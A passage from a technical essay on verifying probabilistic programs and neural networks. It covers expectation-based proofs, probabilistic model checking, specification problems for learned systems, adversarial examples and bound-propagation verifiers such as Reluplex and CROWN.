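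(1/3) × [−y ≥ 0] + (2/3) × [y ≥ 0].

If y is negative, only the first bracket is 1, so the answer is 1/3. If y is zero, both brackets are 1, so the answer is 1. If y is positive, the answer is 2/3. A Hoare triple could state only that x ≥ 0 is certain when y is zero.

As in Hoare's method, loops need an invariant, but the invariant is now a number. Its average value after each pass must be at least its value before that pass, and it must never exceed the probability that the loop stops. Its value at the start is then a lower bound on its average value at the end.

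Morgan applies this to a machine that adds up a list of N numbers. After adding a number, the machine should move on to the next, but does so only with probability c. Otherwise it sticks and adds the same number again. The invariant is cᵐ if the total is right so far and m numbers remain, and 0 if the total is wrong. Here cᵐ is the probability of getting through the rest of the list without sticking. In one pass, the machine moves on with probability c, after which the invariant is cᵐ⁻¹. If it sticks, the invariant is at least 0. The invariant's average value after the pass is therefore at least c × cᵐ⁻¹ = cᵐ, as the rule requires. The loop also stops with at least this probability, since it stops if the machine never sticks. At the start m = N, so the final total is right with probability at least cᴺ. For ten numbers and c = 0.99, that is about 0.904.

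The true probability may be higher. If every number on the list is 0, adding one of them twice doesn't change the total, so it is always right. Morgan argues that the exact probability would depend on the list's contents in such complicated ways that the method would be impractical if it always required an exact answer.

### What had held probabilistic proofs back

Kozen's work had little influence on program proofs for more than a decade. Morgan, McIver and Sanders (1999), in *Probably Hoare?*, call his idea "beautiful" and attribute its limited influence to its lack of unspecified choices. Specifications often leave choices open. If a program must find a square root of 9, either 3 or −3 will do. Dijkstra's programming language had a command for such choices, which programmers used to turn a specification into a finished program step by step. This kind of choice is called "demonic" because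 a proof has to work even if the choice always goes as badly as possible. Kozen replaced the command with random choice instead of keeping both, so his theory could not describe an unfinished design.

A demonic choice differs from a random choice whose odds are unknown. *Probabilistic Computations* compares a fair coin with a blindfolded oracle who announces how a coin has landed. The fair coin will land heads ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024. Nobody can assign a probability to ten correct announcements, because the oracle may be guessing, cheating or following some pattern.

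In the 1990s, researchers including Morgan and McIver added a rule that the pre-expectation of a demonic choice is the smaller of its options' pre-expectations. A factory might make devices that run Morgan's example with different probabilities, between 1/3 and 3/4, of setting x to −y. A buyer can treat that probability as a demonic choice.

| Initial value of y | Probability that x ≥ 0, if −y has probability 1/3 | Guaranteed probability, if it is between 1/3 and 3/4 |
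|---|---|---|
| negative | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| zero | 1 | 1 |
| positive | 2/3 | 1/4 |

Morgan and colleagues show that, once a program contains demonic choices, one cannot simply keep Hoare's true-or-false conditions and attach a probability to the whole triple, as in "with probability at least 1/2, this program makes x equal to 3". In one program, a demonic choice either sets x to A or flips a fair coin to set it to B or C. In a second program, the coin comes first. After heads, a demonic choice sets x to A or B, and after tails, to A or C. Both programs guarantee any given condition on x with the same probability. For example, both guarantee "x is not B" with probability 1/2 and "x is B" with probability 0.

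We can now add a further step that always succeeds if x is B, half the time if x is A, and never if x is C. After the first program, this step succeeds with probability 1/2 whichever choice is made. After the second, the worst choices are A after heads and C after tails, so the guaranteed probability of success is only 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4. A proof about a large program has to combine facts about its parts, and the triples with probabilities attached leave out a fact needed to work out this guarantee. Expectations include it because they can give each final state its own value, such as 1/2 for A.

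Morgan and colleagues use the method to prove that repeating a primality test works. They assume that each pick exposes a composite number with probability at least 1/2. The "at least" is itself a demonic choice, needed because the share of witnesses varies from number to number. For a composite number with m picks left and no witness yet, the invariant is 1 − 1/2ᵐ. One more pick either finds a witness, after which the answer is certainly right, or leaves m − 1 picks:

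1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (1 − 1/2ᵐ⁻¹) = 1 − 1/2ᵐ.

With Rabin's figure of three-quarters, the same calculation gives 1 − 1/4ᵐ. Only the assumption about a single pick needs number theory, and Morgan and colleagues thought the rest of the proof suitable for second-year undergraduates. They regretted that textbooks had for years not included such proofs.

### Checking every state, with probabilities

Researchers extended model checking to probabilistic systems in the 1980s. A conventional model checker works with a list of which states can follow which. In a Markov chain, each of these steps also has a probability, which depends only on the current state. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson designed PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) for stating requirements about such models. Formulas in an ordinary temporal logic state that something happens on every path or on some path. PCTL formulas can instead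 set a limit on the probability that it happens. For example, "P≥0.97 [F delivered]" means that the message is eventually delivered with probability at least 0.97. The best-known tool for checking such requirements is PRISM, which Kwiatkowska, Parker and their colleagues developed.

Suppose a device sends a message and tries again if the attempt fails, but sometimes gives up. It has three states, and each row of this table gives the probabilities of the next state.

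| Current state | Sending | Delivered | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Delivered | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Abandoned | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let x be the probability that a message is eventually delivered, starting from "sending". On the next step, the message is delivered with probability 0.90 or returns to the same situation with probability 0.08. So x = 0.90 + 0.08x, which gives x = 0.90/0.92 ≈ 0.978. The requirement P≥0.97 [F delivered] is therefore true, and P≥0.98 [F delivered] is false. Similarly, the average number of attempts t satisfies t = 1 + 0.08t, so t ≈ 1.09. The same method works for larger models, though a model with a million states can need a million such equations.

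If the device never gave up, and each attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, the message would be delivered with probability 1. A conventional model checker would still report a counterexample, the path on which every attempt fails. A PCTL property requiring delivery with probability 1 would hold, because that path has probability zero.

For large models, programs usually solve the equations by successive approximation. One method approaches the answer from both below and above. Substituting 0 for x on the right side of the equation gives 0.90, and repeating the step gives 0.972 and 0.97776. Starting from 1 gives 0.98, 0.9784 and 0.978272. The answer lies between the two sequences unless rounding errors push one of them past it. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) presents an implementation whose proof covers the computer's rounded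 arithmetic. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), the model checker instead supplies evidence that a separate program can check.

The "MDPs" in these titles are Markov decision processes, which add demonic choice to a Markov chain. Kwiatkowska and Parker recommend probabilities for the parts of a system whose distributions are known and demonic choice for an unknown environment. Suppose that interference sometimes affects the device, and that an attempt then delivers the message with probability 0.60, leaves it waiting with probability 0.30 and ends in giving up with probability 0.10. Nobody knows how often there is interference. The guaranteed probability of delivery is the solution of

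x = the smaller of 0.90 + 0.08x and 0.60 + 0.30x.

The worst case is constant interference, where x = 0.60/0.70 ≈ 0.857. The message therefore gets through with probability at least 0.857, whatever the pattern of interference. The modeller needed probabilities for each condition, but didn't need to know how often each condition occurs.

These methods still have to cover every state, so they can run out of memory. Statistical model checking, which Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons introduced in 2002, avoids this by simulating random runs of the model and counting how many meet the requirement. Simulating ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent runs is enough to estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, however many states the model has. For an error of at most 0.01 with 99 percent confidence, that is 26,492 runs. If 25,900 of them delivered the message, the estimate would be 0.978, give or take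 0.01.

The result is no longer a proof that the probability lies in that range, because an unlucky sample could give a wrong estimate. At most about one estimate in a hundred would be off by more than 0.01. Lowering that error bound to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs. Demonic choice is also hard to simulate, because one has to decide when interference occurs, and the estimate then applies only to that pattern of interference.

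### Machine-checked proofs about random programs

The most practically important recent proof concerns differential privacy, a way to publish statistics about people without revealing who is in the data. A hospital that publishes how many patients have a genetic mutation first adds random noise to the count. The definition compares two sets of records, t and t′, that differ by one person. A program M is ε-private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

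Pr[M(t) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(t′) is in S].

With ε = 0.1, including any one person in the data raises the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 percent. This requirement relates two probability distributions, so a single run cannot satisfy or violate it.

The guarantee depends on noise with exactly the right distribution. Many programs generated this noise with rounded arithmetic, and attackers learned to exploit the small errors. In *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) wrote noise generators that avoid rounding and proved in Lean that their outputs follow the intended distributions. The development, called SampCert, has more than 12,000 lines of proof. Amazon Web Services uses the generators in its products. The generators ran more than twice as fast as an earlier implementation of the same method, partly because the team had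 proved that two algorithms give the same distribution, so the program could switch to whichever was faster. The team had not deployed its verified programs for computing the private statistics, and these would have been harder to fit into Amazon's existing database.

Somebody had to write the SampCert proofs by hand. Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Caesar*, describe a more automatic tool based on pre-expectations. The user supplies the program, the bound to prove and an invariant for each loop. Caesar turns these into inequalities and passes them to a general-purpose solver, which confirms them, finds a counterexample or gives up. One of their examples is a protocol that sends a number of packets over a channel that loses each attempt with probability 0.01. It makes a limited number of attempts per packet and stops if they all fail. Caesar proves that the probability of stopping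 this way is at most

1 − (1 − 0.01^attempts)^packets.

With two attempts per packet and 100 packets, that is about 1 percent. The proof covers any number of attempts and packets, whereas a model checker would usually need a separate model for each combination.

Neither Caesar nor any other verifier can settle every question about random programs. Kaminski (2019), in *Advanced Weakest Precondition Calculi for Probabilistic Programs*, proved that deciding whether they terminate is strictly harder than deciding whether ordinary programs do, which is already impossible in general. If a program's probability of failure is above 0.01, a computer can eventually confirm this by following more and more runs and adding up the probabilities of those that fail. Safety engineers need to know that the probability is below 0.01, but no procedure can confirm every true claim of that kind, because runs that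 have not finished might still fail. This difficulty probably also contributed to the delay that Morgan and colleagues blamed on the loss of demonic choice, although it does not affect simple loops like theirs.

Researchers are still working on how demonic and random choices should interact. Suppose that a program tosses a coin and a demonic choice then guesses the result. Taking the smaller value after the toss assumes that the choice can depend on how the coin landed, so the guess is always right. If the guess comes first, it is right only half the time. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) develops proofs for the case in between, in which an opponent acts during the program but cannot see the random results. Two other projects bring probability into existing proof systems. *First Steps Towards Probabilistic Iris* (2026) deals with random programs that also allocate memory as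 they run, and *A Cost-Aware Probability Monad for Liquid Haskell* (2026) deals with the average cost of running a program. In the Liquid Haskell project, a solver proves many of the simpler results with little help, but a person still has to guide the harder proofs.

### Where the numbers come from

All these proofs take some probabilities as given. The 0.01 in the retransmission protocol is part of the program text, and the 0.90 in the three-state example came from whoever drew up the table. The verifier proves a theorem about those numbers. The theorem remains true for a channel that loses one attempt in 100, but if the real channel loses one in ten, the protocol with two attempts and 100 packets fails with probability 63 percent, not 1 percent.

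The assumption is easiest to defend when the program makes the random choices itself. Rabin's test and the privacy software need only a good source of random numbers, which engineers can design and examine separately. SampCert assumes that all 256 values of a random byte are equally likely. Even this assumption can fail, because most programs use a formula that only imitates randomness. The number 1 is never a witness, so if a broken generator always returned 1, Rabin's test would report every number as prime.

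A loss rate, by contrast, has to be measured, and so does the input distribution behind any bound on how often a neural network fails. McIver and Morgan point out in *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems* that demonic choice lets people work with a range when they do not know the exact probability. An engineer who knows only that the channel loses at most 2 percent of attempts can still prove that the protocol fails with probability at most about 4 percent.

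But the range covers only what the modeller thought to leave open. The calculation also assumes that losses are independent, so two attempts in a row fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01. Real interference may last long enough to spoil both. If the second attempt fails whenever the first does, it adds no protection, and the protocol fails with probability 63 percent, even though the channel loses exactly 1 percent of first attempts, as the modeller assumed.

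## Why do learned systems resist the methods built for programs?

An engineer can measure how often a channel loses messages, but it is much harder to say how often each possible image will reach a car's camera. A proof about the car's vision system has to assume something about those images. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing argues that learned systems need new methods because the systems and the properties people want from them are probabilistic, and because the systems depend on data. Wing suggests that the second reason may matter more.

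### Data in the verification question

Wing rewrites the verification question as D, M ⊨ P, meaning that, given data D, the learned system M satisfies the property P. D includes both the available data, which developers use for training and testing, and the unseen data that the system will process in use. Because developers can't inspect the unseen data, they can only make assumptions about it, for instance by describing a random process that generates it.

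A conventional property usually starts with "for all", as in "for all whole numbers x and y" or "for all orders in which two programs lock their files". Wing suggests that for a learned system, "for all" could range over data distributions. The proof need not cover every distribution, since a learned system is meant to work only on those that the real world produces. For a program that selects job applicants for interview, the property might be "for every population of applicants similar to the one in the training data, the program is fair". Somebody then has to define "similar" as well as "fair". If "similar" means that the share of each age group differs by at most five percentage points, the guarantee no longer applies when a new employer attracts mostly graduates in their twenties.

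Wing also points out a circularity, since anyone who describes the unseen data has to make assumptions, and these may be the same assumptions that went into building the system. Suppose a developer trains a pedestrian detector only on daylight images and describes the unseen data as "images like these". A proof about such images could be correct, but it wouldn't cover night images, because the description would omit them for the same reason the training data did. Wing compares this to conventional verification, where people also have to trust E and P, and suggests two remedies. Developers can check the description of D with separate statistical methods, or they can start with a description small enough to inspect by hand and refine it when verification exposes problems. In the pedestrian example, a statistical check would reveal the omission only if someone had collected night images.

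The question can include data without involving probability. According to the notes of Wing's June 2025 lecture, also called *Trustworthy AI*, the symbol ⊨ may stand for a probabilistic logic or for interval analysis, which calculates the range of values that each number in a network can take but not how likely each value is.

### Where chance enters

A trained network is a fixed function and its weights are not probabilities, so Wing's first reason, that learned systems are inherently probabilistic, is only partly right.

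Language models seem to be the obvious exception, because they produce probabilities and give different answers to the same question. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example with a customer-service agent, a program that lets a language model choose actions. The model scores each of four possible next steps. To turn a score z into a probability, the program divides e^(z/T) by the sum of that quantity over all four steps, where T is a setting called the temperature.

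| Next step | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Pass the case to a person | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Everything in the table follows from a fixed calculation. If the program always takes the step with the highest score, it will look up the order every time. Chance enters only if the program draws one of the steps at random, and even then it makes the same choice again if it starts its random-number formula from the same number, or "seed".

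Commercial language model services often give different answers to the same prompt even when they always take the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a model with 235 billion weights answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times in this mode and gave 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The server processed requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on the server's load, affected the order in which it added numbers and therefore how it rounded them. With the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same, but in a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for a batch of work from 26 seconds to 42. A verifier could treat the server's load as part of the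 environment, without assigning it any probabilities.

Training is random too, because developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs, ten for each of five sizes of language model. Within each size, the runs differ only in their random seeds. Most runs went much the same way, but a few were outliers. In the experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar usually quoted for a test score. This randomness matters for a guarantee about a training recipe, but not for a guarantee about one finished network, whose weights are already fixed.

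The only remaining source of unpredictability is the inputs, which are unpredictable for any program, including the Pentium's division circuit. So "inherently probabilistic" fairly describes a language model that draws its words at random, but it does not distinguish an image classifier from ordinary software.

### Defining a pedestrian

Seshia and colleagues start from what a verifier needs and list five challenges: modelling the environment, writing a formal specification, modelling the learned system, building algorithms that can do the calculations, and designing systems to be correct from the outset. Probability can come up in any of these but is not a separate challenge on the list.

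The specification is hardest to supply for vision systems. In a set of lecture slides, Seshia asks how one would specify "a car". Similarly, a pedestrian detector should answer "pedestrian" exactly when the image shows one. An image is a grid of numbers, so the verifier needs a rule for deciding which grids show a pedestrian. The rule would have to include a child half hidden by a parked van and exclude a life-size figure on a poster. Nobody knows how to write it. If somebody did, engineers could run the rule instead of the network. Developers instead use labelled examples, which specify the right answer only for those images.

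Verifiers therefore usually prove other properties. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes research as concentrated on a narrow set of them, above all local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. Local robustness is easy to write as a formula because it does not refer to pedestrians. For the same reason, a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies it perfectly.

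Engineers can also specify the car's behaviour and leave the network's own task undefined. "The car never hits a pedestrian" concerns positions in the street, which they can describe in metres. The difficult part is then modelling the environment, because a proof has to connect those positions with the images that reach the camera.

Engineers who rely on testing can also specify the conditions under which a requirement applies. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends doing this for every performance requirement, for example by stating how far the camera has deteriorated. The simulations in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) illustrate why. A detector that was merely inconsistent in the baseline test failed systematically when the pedestrian was a child. It also failed at short distances and got worse in fog. The fog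 test had only five runs for each type of pedestrian, enough to reveal a weakness but not to estimate how often it matters. A requirement can also list only the conditions its writers have thought of, and somebody had to think of varying the pedestrian's size.

### Specifying what a language model should do

Companies write their requirements for a language model's behavior in prose documents. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how fully these documents determine what a model should do. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Complying conflicts with giving sound business advice. Twelve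 leading models responded in substantially different ways to more than 70,000 of the requests.

Zhang and colleagues then had three AI models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. Any two judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three judges scored 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. In some cases the principles contradicted one another. Where the five models differed most, all five broke the specification in 9.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent where they differed least.

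These requests were deliberately awkward, and judges would probably agree more often about ordinary ones. But a verifier needs a property P that is either true or false of every answer. If competent readers disagree about whether an answer complies, there is no definite claim to prove, and if two principles conflict, no system can satisfy both.

Some requirements for agents are much more precise. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's plan as a finite list of actions and a safety property as a formula in temporal logic. "Log in before reading customer data" is such a property. The plan "log in, read data, send report" satisfies it, and "read data, log in, send report" does not, whatever process produced them.

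Even here, someone has to translate the requirement into logic. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification was the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but a wrong translation is dangerous because it can look as formal as a correct one. If a model reverses the order of logging in and reading, a verifier will approve a plan with those steps in the wrong order. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies the same weakness in the verification of ordinary programs, where the usual tools check a program against its specification but offer little help in checking the specification against what people meant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes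 that language models draft requirements, which consistency checks, test results and human reviewers would gradually confirm or correct.

### Environment, structure, size and retraining

The seL4 team could use a manual to describe the processor, but no manual describes how people behave on a street. If pedestrians in the model may do anything, one of them can step out a metre in front of a moving car, and every car fails verification. If they always wait for a gap in the traffic, the proof is easy but useless. The right limits on their behaviour lie between these extremes, and only observation of real streets can help to set them. Conventional verification also has this modelling problem. *Sciduction* (2012) notes that it can take several months to model even a relatively simple microcontroller for proofs about timing.

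*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests proving that a system acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids having to model the world. This suits a program that stores its beliefs as sentences, like the one McCarthy and Hayes imagined. The verifier can read those beliefs and check that the action follows from them, but a neural network has no list of beliefs to read.

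The same paper expressed the hope that people would build AI from separate components and combine guarantees about each into a guarantee about the whole. Engineers can still do this for a car with a separate vision system and braking controller, but not inside the vision network. Turing's checker could use the total of each column, and Hoare supplied the invariant x = r + y × q. A network has layers, but nobody decided what the 400th number in the third layer should represent, so nobody can write a similar statement of what that layer must deliver to the next one. A verifier can calculate that number's range, but has no designer's intention to work from.

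This lack of structure makes size a more serious obstacle. The model in the Feynman experiment has 235 billion weights, while seL4 has 8,700 lines of C. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible inputs of 20 tokens. Having so many inputs does not rule out a proof, since Hoare's proof covers infinitely many pairs of inputs with one short invariant. But without an invariant, a verifier has to divide the inputs into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

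Finally, a proof about a network applies to one set of weights, and retraining may change all of them. ONCOCIN's builders could change one rule and recheck only the rules it affected, but a verifier usually can't check a small part of a retrained network on its own. A proof about one of the 50 PolyPythias networks would not apply to the other 49. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies sometimes change their commercial models silently, so users may not know that a proof no longer applies. Retraining is a serious obstacle mainly because verification is slow. If it were automatic and fast, developers could repeat it for each version.

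### Is the gap between logic and probability the main obstacle?

There is a good case that learned systems resist methods built for programs because of the gap between logic and probability. No detector finds every pedestrian, so a buyer learns almost nothing from a single miss and wants to know how often the detector misses. Many definitions of fairness compare rates between groups, so no single decision can satisfy or violate them.

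The case is even stronger for agents, because some measures of their reliability compare repeated runs of the same task, and a proof about a single run cannot express such a measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines 12 measures of reliability, including several of this kind. For example, if an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The paper also reports tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, in which reliability improved only slightly as the models became more capable.

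True-or-false requirements can also be too strict for a system that draws its words at random. In the customer-service example, "the agent never denies a valid request" is false at every temperature above zero, because the formula gives each option a positive probability, however low its score. Similarly, if the program can draw any token, a language model has some chance of saying almost anything it should never say. A conventional verifier would reject nearly all such models, whether they fail one time in ten or one time in a billion.

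But people could state and prove claims about rates long before these systems existed. "The agent denies a valid request with probability at most 0.001" has the same form as the PCTL requirements of the 1980s, and Morgan's expectations can handle averages. Wing's article itself mentions existing probabilistic tools, including FairSquare, which verifies the fairness of learned models. Developers can also remove some of the randomness. If the agent draws only from the three highest-scoring steps in the table, the probability of denying that request is zero.

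Even a calculator that could instantly find the exact probability of any event for a network of any size would not let an engineer find out how likely a detector is to miss a pedestrian. The calculation also requires a specification of which images show pedestrians and a distribution of how often each image occurs, and the engineer can supply neither. The calculator would overcome only the obstacle of size. An engineer who had the specification and the distribution but no such calculator could at least use existing methods to state the question precisely, though those methods might not be able to answer it for a large network.

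The rules in expert systems were largely logical and people could read them, yet half of the systems in NASA's survey had no documented requirements, and Preece found few proofs that such programs did what their users needed. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) reports that people widely regard missing specifications as a major bottleneck for ordinary software too.

The difficulty of specifying a task helps explain why learned systems are especially hard to verify, even though, as a defender of the thesis could point out, ordinary software shares it. It is more severe for learned systems because people turn to learning largely for tasks that they cannot specify. Given enough time, the French railway's clerks could have written down all 3,000 pay rates, but more time does not help someone who has no idea how to define a pedestrian in pixels.

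If the gap were the main obstacle, probabilistic properties should be the ones that resist proof. The examples below divide along a different line.

| Property | Kind | Is there a precise definition? | Have people proved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seL4 kernel does nothing that its specification rules out | true or false | yes | yes |
| SampCert's noise generators have the intended distributions | probabilistic | yes | yes |
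| A detector recognises every pedestrian | true or false | no | no |
| A chatbot gives a good answer at least 99 percent of the time | probabilistic | no | no |

*AutoAssumption* (2026) uses Lean to prove properties of the software that runs language models, and finds the same division within a single field. A proof can establish a claim about probabilities, such as that a program draws tokens from exactly the intended distribution, but it cannot show that the answers are good, because their quality depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands.

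The gap between logic and probability is therefore a real obstacle, but a lesser one. For vision and conversation, the main obstacle is that nobody can say precisely what counts as correct or which inputs will arrive. The problem of predicting inputs is close to McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 complaint that people lack the information to choose the probabilities, and a better calculus does not provide that information. Local robustness has an exact definition and involves no probabilities, but it is still very hard to prove for a large network because the calculation is so large.

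## What can be proved true or false about a neural network?

Most proofs about neural networks concern local robustness, the property that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. Researchers chose this property partly because they could write it as a formula and partly because experiments had shown that networks lack it.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a photograph that people hardly noticed could make an image classifier mislabel it. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. An attacker typically works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the score of the right label, then changes every pixel accordingly.

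Ian Goodfellow and colleagues soon suggested this works because tiny changes add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a score is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by 1 or −1. Changing every number by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, can move the score by 3,072/255 ≈ 12. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 0.2, so random testing is unlikely to reveal the problem.

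Language models are also sensitive to small changes in their input. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced single words with synonyms and found that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, changed its prediction of the next token in 21 percent of cases. Some of these changes in prediction may be reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

A successful attack gives a counterexample, but a failed one does not prove that none exists. It is also impossible to test every image. If each of the 3,072 numbers can move up or down by at most two steps, there are 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, possible images.

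Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, give the standard definition of local robustness. Let N be a classifier that computes a score Nᵢ(x) for each label i, and let c be the label it gives to the original input x₀. The network is locally robust at x₀, for changes of size ε, if

N_c(x) > Nᵢ(x) for every label i other than c and every input x whose numbers each differ from the corresponding numbers in x₀ by at most ε.

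A verifier therefore has to show that the smallest lead of c over any other label, across all these inputs, is above zero.

### A network with two units

A very small network is enough to show why this is difficult. Write ReLU(z) for the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero (the name is short for "rectified linear unit"), and consider

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1.

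The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of each number in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so y lies between 0 and 2.

That range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent. They can't both output 1, since the first does so only if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

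A proof can instead consider which unit is active, meaning that it receives a positive total and passes it on:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

These cases cover every input, so the property is true. Each case is easy to check because the network is a linear formula once we know which units are active.

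Two cases are enough here because the sign of x₁ − x₂ determines whether each unit is active. If n units can be active or inactive independently, there are 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

### Reluplex

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to verify neural networks with 300 units each. The networks belonged to a version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 such networks, each with about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five numbers about the two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, and scores five possible pieces of advice.

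Because the inputs are physical quantities, Katz and colleagues could write ten requirements that covered whole regions of the sky. One was that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex combined a standard method for solving linear inequalities with a way of postponing case splits, so that it split on a unit only when necessary. Its running times still ranged from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished.

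Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, which was already known to be NP-complete. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" can all be true at once.

A network can encode such a list, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if c is true and a and b are false, which is the only way to break the condition above. In the other seven cases it outputs 0. With one unit like this for each condition, the total is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. Inputs such as 0.5 can also make the total 0, so the network also computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A fast verifier that could always tell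 whether some input makes all these quantities 0 would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT, which nobody has found.

The result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier. It also shows that anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, while a proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The leading verifiers use better bounds to avoid most of the cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain a method called CROWN, which encloses each unit between straight lines. If a unit's total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

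ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the two-unit network, l = −1 and u = 1, so each ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

This proves the property without splitting into cases. It works where intervals failed because the bounds are still formulas in x₁ and x₂, so the two inputs cancel out.

Straight lines are not always enough. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use a slightly larger example, with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3:

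- first layer: a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)
- second layer: p = ReLU(4a − 2b) and q = ReLU(2a + b)
- output: q − 2p

Suppose that we want to prove that the output never exceeds 23.

| Method | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 32 |
| Straight lines | 24.3 |
| Straight lines, with the best slope for the lower bound on p | 23.9 |
| Straight lines, in two cases | 14 if b's unit is inactive, 22.7 if it is active |
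| True maximum | about 18.9 |

The property is true, but the first three methods cannot prove it. Splitting on a single unit is enough to prove it, because both bounds are then below 23. Many different lines lie below a ReLU, so the slopes can vary, and a program can search for the slopes that give the tightest result.

Branch and bound applies this idea automatically:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the lead of the right label. If it is above zero, the property is proved.
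2. If not, choose a unit that could be either active or inactive, and split the problem into those two cases.
3. Repeat this for each case until every bound is above zero, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition from 2021 to 2024 and again in 2026, works this way. Its speed comes largely from graphics processors, which can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases at once. Ren and colleagues found that the bound almost always improves with each split, so their program skips steps by splitting on several units at once, and goes back if it has gone too far. On 500 image problems, this cut the average time by 17 to 30 percent.

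Memory also limits what can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated that one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds. They divided the weights between two processors, which reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks without changing the bounds. A second scheme halved the memory but used intervals in places, and on a six-layer network its bounds were off by about 750.

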